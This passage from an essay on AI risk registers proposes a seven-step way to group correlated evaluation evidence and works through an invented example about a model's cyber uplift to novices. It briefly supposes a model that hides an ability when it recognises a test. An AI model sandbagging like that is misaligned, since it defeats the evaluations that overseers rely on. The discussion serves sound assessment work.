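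The probabilistic risk assessment workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues is closer to a register that records the reasoning behind its entries. Assessors document their evidence and assumptions, trace uncertainty explicitly, and reconcile theoretical analysis with test results. The workbook then combines their estimates in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues list tracking uncertainty through "causal chains and system dependencies" among the strengths of probabilistic risk assessment. These dependencies concern how parts of a system affect one another, not whether two tests share an error. Assessors could record shared errors when they reconcile their sources.

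### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below combines parts of these documents with methods from medicine, intelligence analysis and safety assurance. The grouping rule, the strength bands and the combination of steps are new, and nobody has tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

| Step | What the assessors record | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Model version, users, outcome and threshold | GRADE's question format |
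| 2. List the items with their provenance | Who produced each item, when, and with what data, prompts and tools | Intelligence analysis; the EU code |
| 3. Group items that one fault could make wrong | The fault that defines each group | New, based on argument legs and checks for duplicate trials |
| 4. Rate each group | Whether it supports the claim, and how strongly | Likelihood ratios and GRADE's reasons for rating down; the bands are new |
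| 5. Combine the groups | The assumption about dependence, and the result under an alternative | Adapted from Bloomfield and Rushby |
| 6. Name the strongest defeater | The most serious specific reason for doubt | Assurance 2.0 |
| 7. Say what would change the rating | Results or events that would prompt a new assessment | Measures 7.2 and 7.6 of the EU code |

The second step depends on what evaluators disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), acknowledges that disclosure norms vary. If the assessors can't find out which prompts an evaluator used, they should record the prompts as unknown rather than assume they were different.

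For the third step, assessors can take each pair of items and ask what single fault could make both wrong. They should write down the specific fault, such as "poor prompts", because readers can't check the group from a vague label like "related tests". Some faults affect more than one group. For example, a model that hides an ability when it recognises a test might do so in both a developer's test and a novice trial. Assessors can leave the two in separate groups if the risk of this seems small, but they should then mention it in the fifth step.

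In the fourth step, evidence is weak if it changes the odds on the claim by a factor of less than 3, moderate from 3 to 10, and strong above 10. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so a register should use the same ones throughout. Assessors who can't estimate a likelihood ratio can still use the three labels if they give their reasons.

### Grouping the invented evidence

The claim in the invented entry needs a model version and a threshold. Suppose it now reads: "Without its safeguards, version 1 of the model could raise the share of untrained users who complete an attack on a small firm's network by at least 10 percentage points." The model's refusals and the provider's monitoring affect the likelihood of harm, which the entry will record separately.

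| Group (invented) | Fault that could make it wrong | Likelihood ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C: no material help found | Poor prompts or tools | 0.20 | Moderate, against the claim |
| D and E: high benchmark scores | Memorised solutions | 1.4 | Weak, for the claim |
| F: slightly better results with AI | Chance, in a small trial | 1.3 | Weak, for the claim |
| G: the panel's judgement | Any error in A to F | 0.9 | Adds little to A to F |

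The first ratio comes from the earlier calculation with shared elicitation. For D and E, that calculation covered only whether the model is skilled at security problems it hasn't seen, so the assessors need a further assumption to reach the claim about novices. Suppose 70% of models that could help novices have this skill, and 30% of models that couldn't. An unskilled model gets high scores on both benchmarks with probability 0.406, so the probability of two high scores is

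if the model could help: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.406 ≈ 0.82

if it couldn't: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.406 ≈ 0.58

The ratio is about 1.4, compared with about 2.5 for the narrower claim that the model is skilled. For F, suppose a slight, non-significant benefit would occur 40% of the time if the model could help and 30% of the time if it couldn't.

If the errors in the three groups are independent, the assessors can multiply the ratios. Starting from even odds, A to F give odds of about 0.38 to 1, or a 27% probability that the claim is true. Suppose the panel has read A to F, knows about the common setup, and puts the probability at 25%. As in the earlier panel example, the assessors adopt the panel's figure, so the panel contributes only the change from 27% to 25%.

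The result depends more on the 80% chance that the developer's elicitation was adequate than on any other input, so the assessors should examine that estimate first. Before the panel's judgement is included, the probability of the claim would be 43% if that chance were 60%, and 9% if it were 95%.

### Two versions of the entry

An assessor who counted seven separate confirmations would multiply seven ratios, including the panel's full odds of 1 to 3:

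0.28³ × 1.35² × 1.33 × 0.33 ≈ 0.018

That gives a probability of under 2%. D, E and F all support the claim, but they can't outweigh a single test that was counted three times and a panel that had read it.

Suppose the yearly chance of a damaging attack, with refusals and monitoring in place, is 20% if the claim is true and 0.1% if it is false. The likelihood recorded in the entry is then about 5% if the evidence is grouped and 0.4% if it is counted as seven confirmations.

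| Field (invented) | Seven confirmations | Grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Seven assessments by different teams | One setup tested three times, two benchmarks from one source, a small trial, and a panel that read them all |
| Probability of the claim | 2% | 25%, with 9% to 43% plausible |
| Yearly likelihood of harm | 0.1–1% | 1–10% |
| Confidence | High: many sources | Low: nobody has checked the elicitation, and the attack rates are guesses |
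| Assumption about dependence | None stated | Errors are shared within groups but not between them |
| Strongest defeater | None stated | The developer's prompts and tools may have hidden a real ability |
| What would change the rating | Nothing stated | A test with separate elicitation; a benchmark of unpublished problems; a new model version or a serious incident |

The last row should show how much each possible result would change the assessment. If a test with its own prompts and tools found no sign that the model helps, the probability of the claim would fall from 25% to about 9%, assuming that the two elicitations fail independently. The likelihood would fall to about 2% a year, still in the same band, but the assessors could reasonably raise their confidence. If the test found that the model does help, the likelihood would rise to about 20% a year.

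For D and E, the most useful addition would be a benchmark that no developer could have trained on. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data kept from developers. The program's first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it can't yet settle a question about cyberattacks.

The entry also needs a date for its next review. Under the EU code, developers generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk.

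### Objections to the procedure

If the procedure took a day per entry, a register of 60 entries would occupy one assessor for about three months, and any change to the model could make the work out of date. The EU code allows less detailed documentation for smaller risks and smaller companies, and a register could do the same. For minor harms, assessors could stop after the third step, because a sentence such as "B and C used A's setup" takes little time to write once they know the provenance.

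Grouping can also save money by showing which tests aren't worth buying. Mougan and colleagues propose that regulators require an evaluation only if no other would be at least as effective with a lower burden. Judged alone, a repeat on an existing setup may do well on this criterion because it is cheap, so regulators would have to compare what each evaluation adds to the results they already have.

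A more serious objection is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. MIRI (2024), a research institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, objected to an earlier draft of NIST's misuse guidance because the wording might imply a level of assurance that nobody can yet achieve. The figure of 25% could mislead in the same way. Broad bands help, since the likelihood stays between 1% and 10% whether the chance of adequate elicitation is 60% or 95%. But a poor guess at another input can still change the band. If the yearly chance of an attack, given that the claim is true, were 2% rather than 20%, the likelihood would be 0.6%, in the band below. Assessors with no basis for such inputs would do better to leave the numbers out and keep the groups, the defeater and the reasons.

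Developers could also choose ratings that suit them. A developer could lower the claim's probability from 27% to 9%, without running another test, by raising the assumed chance of adequate elicitation from 80% to 95%. It could also put reassuring tests in separate groups and worrying ones in the same group. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments in their frameworks without clear justification, and that seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

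To limit this, assessors can fix the grouping rule and the strength bands before they see the results, and ask somebody with no stake in the outcome to rate the groups separately. They should also log every change, which makes biased ratings easier to challenge but can't prevent them. The EU code requires a changelog for updated reports, but developers publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce a risk, so the AI Office may be able to detect a convenient grouping that the public can't.

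Some readers will take low confidence to mean low risk, because "Likelihood 1–10%, confidence low" is easy to misremember as "low". Assessors could instead write "poorly known" and note whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. For A, B and C, the main worry is hidden ability, so assessors should note that the risk may be higher than those tests suggest. Sorting the register by severity rather than confidence also keeps a severe but poorly understood harm from dropping to the bottom.

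### Caution, more testing or neither

The case for caution is strongest when a harm would be severe and irreversible, because there would be no chance to apply what was learned from the first mistake. The EU code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data, and its safety margin is also a form of caution. For instance, a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty before deciding that a risk is acceptable.

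Almost every claim about a new model rests on weak evidence at first, so a rule that always required restrictions when evidence was weak would block many harmless uses, including defensive ones.

When evidence is lacking, another test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. Mougan and colleagues argue that starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones helps to reconcile the precautionary principle with the EU law requirement that burdens be proportionate.

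Suppose the attack in the invented entry would cost $100 million, and an extra safeguard would cost $3 million a year and cut the likelihood by 90%. At the current likelihood of 5%, the safeguard is worth buying. The expected yearly cost is $3.5 million with it ($3 million for the safeguard and $0.5 million of remaining risk) and $5.1 million without it.

Now suppose the company can first run a test with separate elicitation. The test has an 18% chance of finding that the model can help. In that case the company buys the safeguard, and the expected cost is $5 million. Otherwise the likelihood falls to 1.8%, so the company does without the safeguard and faces an expected loss of $1.8 million. The average over both outcomes is

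0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ $2.4 million

The test is therefore worth up to $1.1 million. Another test on the developer's setup would be worth nothing for this decision, because the company would buy the safeguard whatever the result.

Sometimes neither caution nor testing is justified. If the same attack would cause only $10 million in losses, the safeguard would save at most $1.8 million a year, even if the company knew that the model could help. No test result could make the safeguard worth $3 million, so the company can leave the evidence weak and spend its testing budget on another entry.

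When a claim is rated low, assessors should therefore ask which decision depends on it, whether a realistic test could change that decision, and who would bear the loss. The attacked firm would lose most of the $100 million, so a developer that counted only its own costs might reject both the safeguard and the test.

Comparing average losses is also a poor guide when a harm can't be undone, or when testing takes months and the model is already in use. In those cases, it is better to restrict the model first and keep it restricted while testing it with separate elicitation. The developer should say in advance which result would justify lifting the restriction. Otherwise, the restriction could be lifted because a fourth test with the old setup showed "no help", or kept indefinitely by demands for more evidence.
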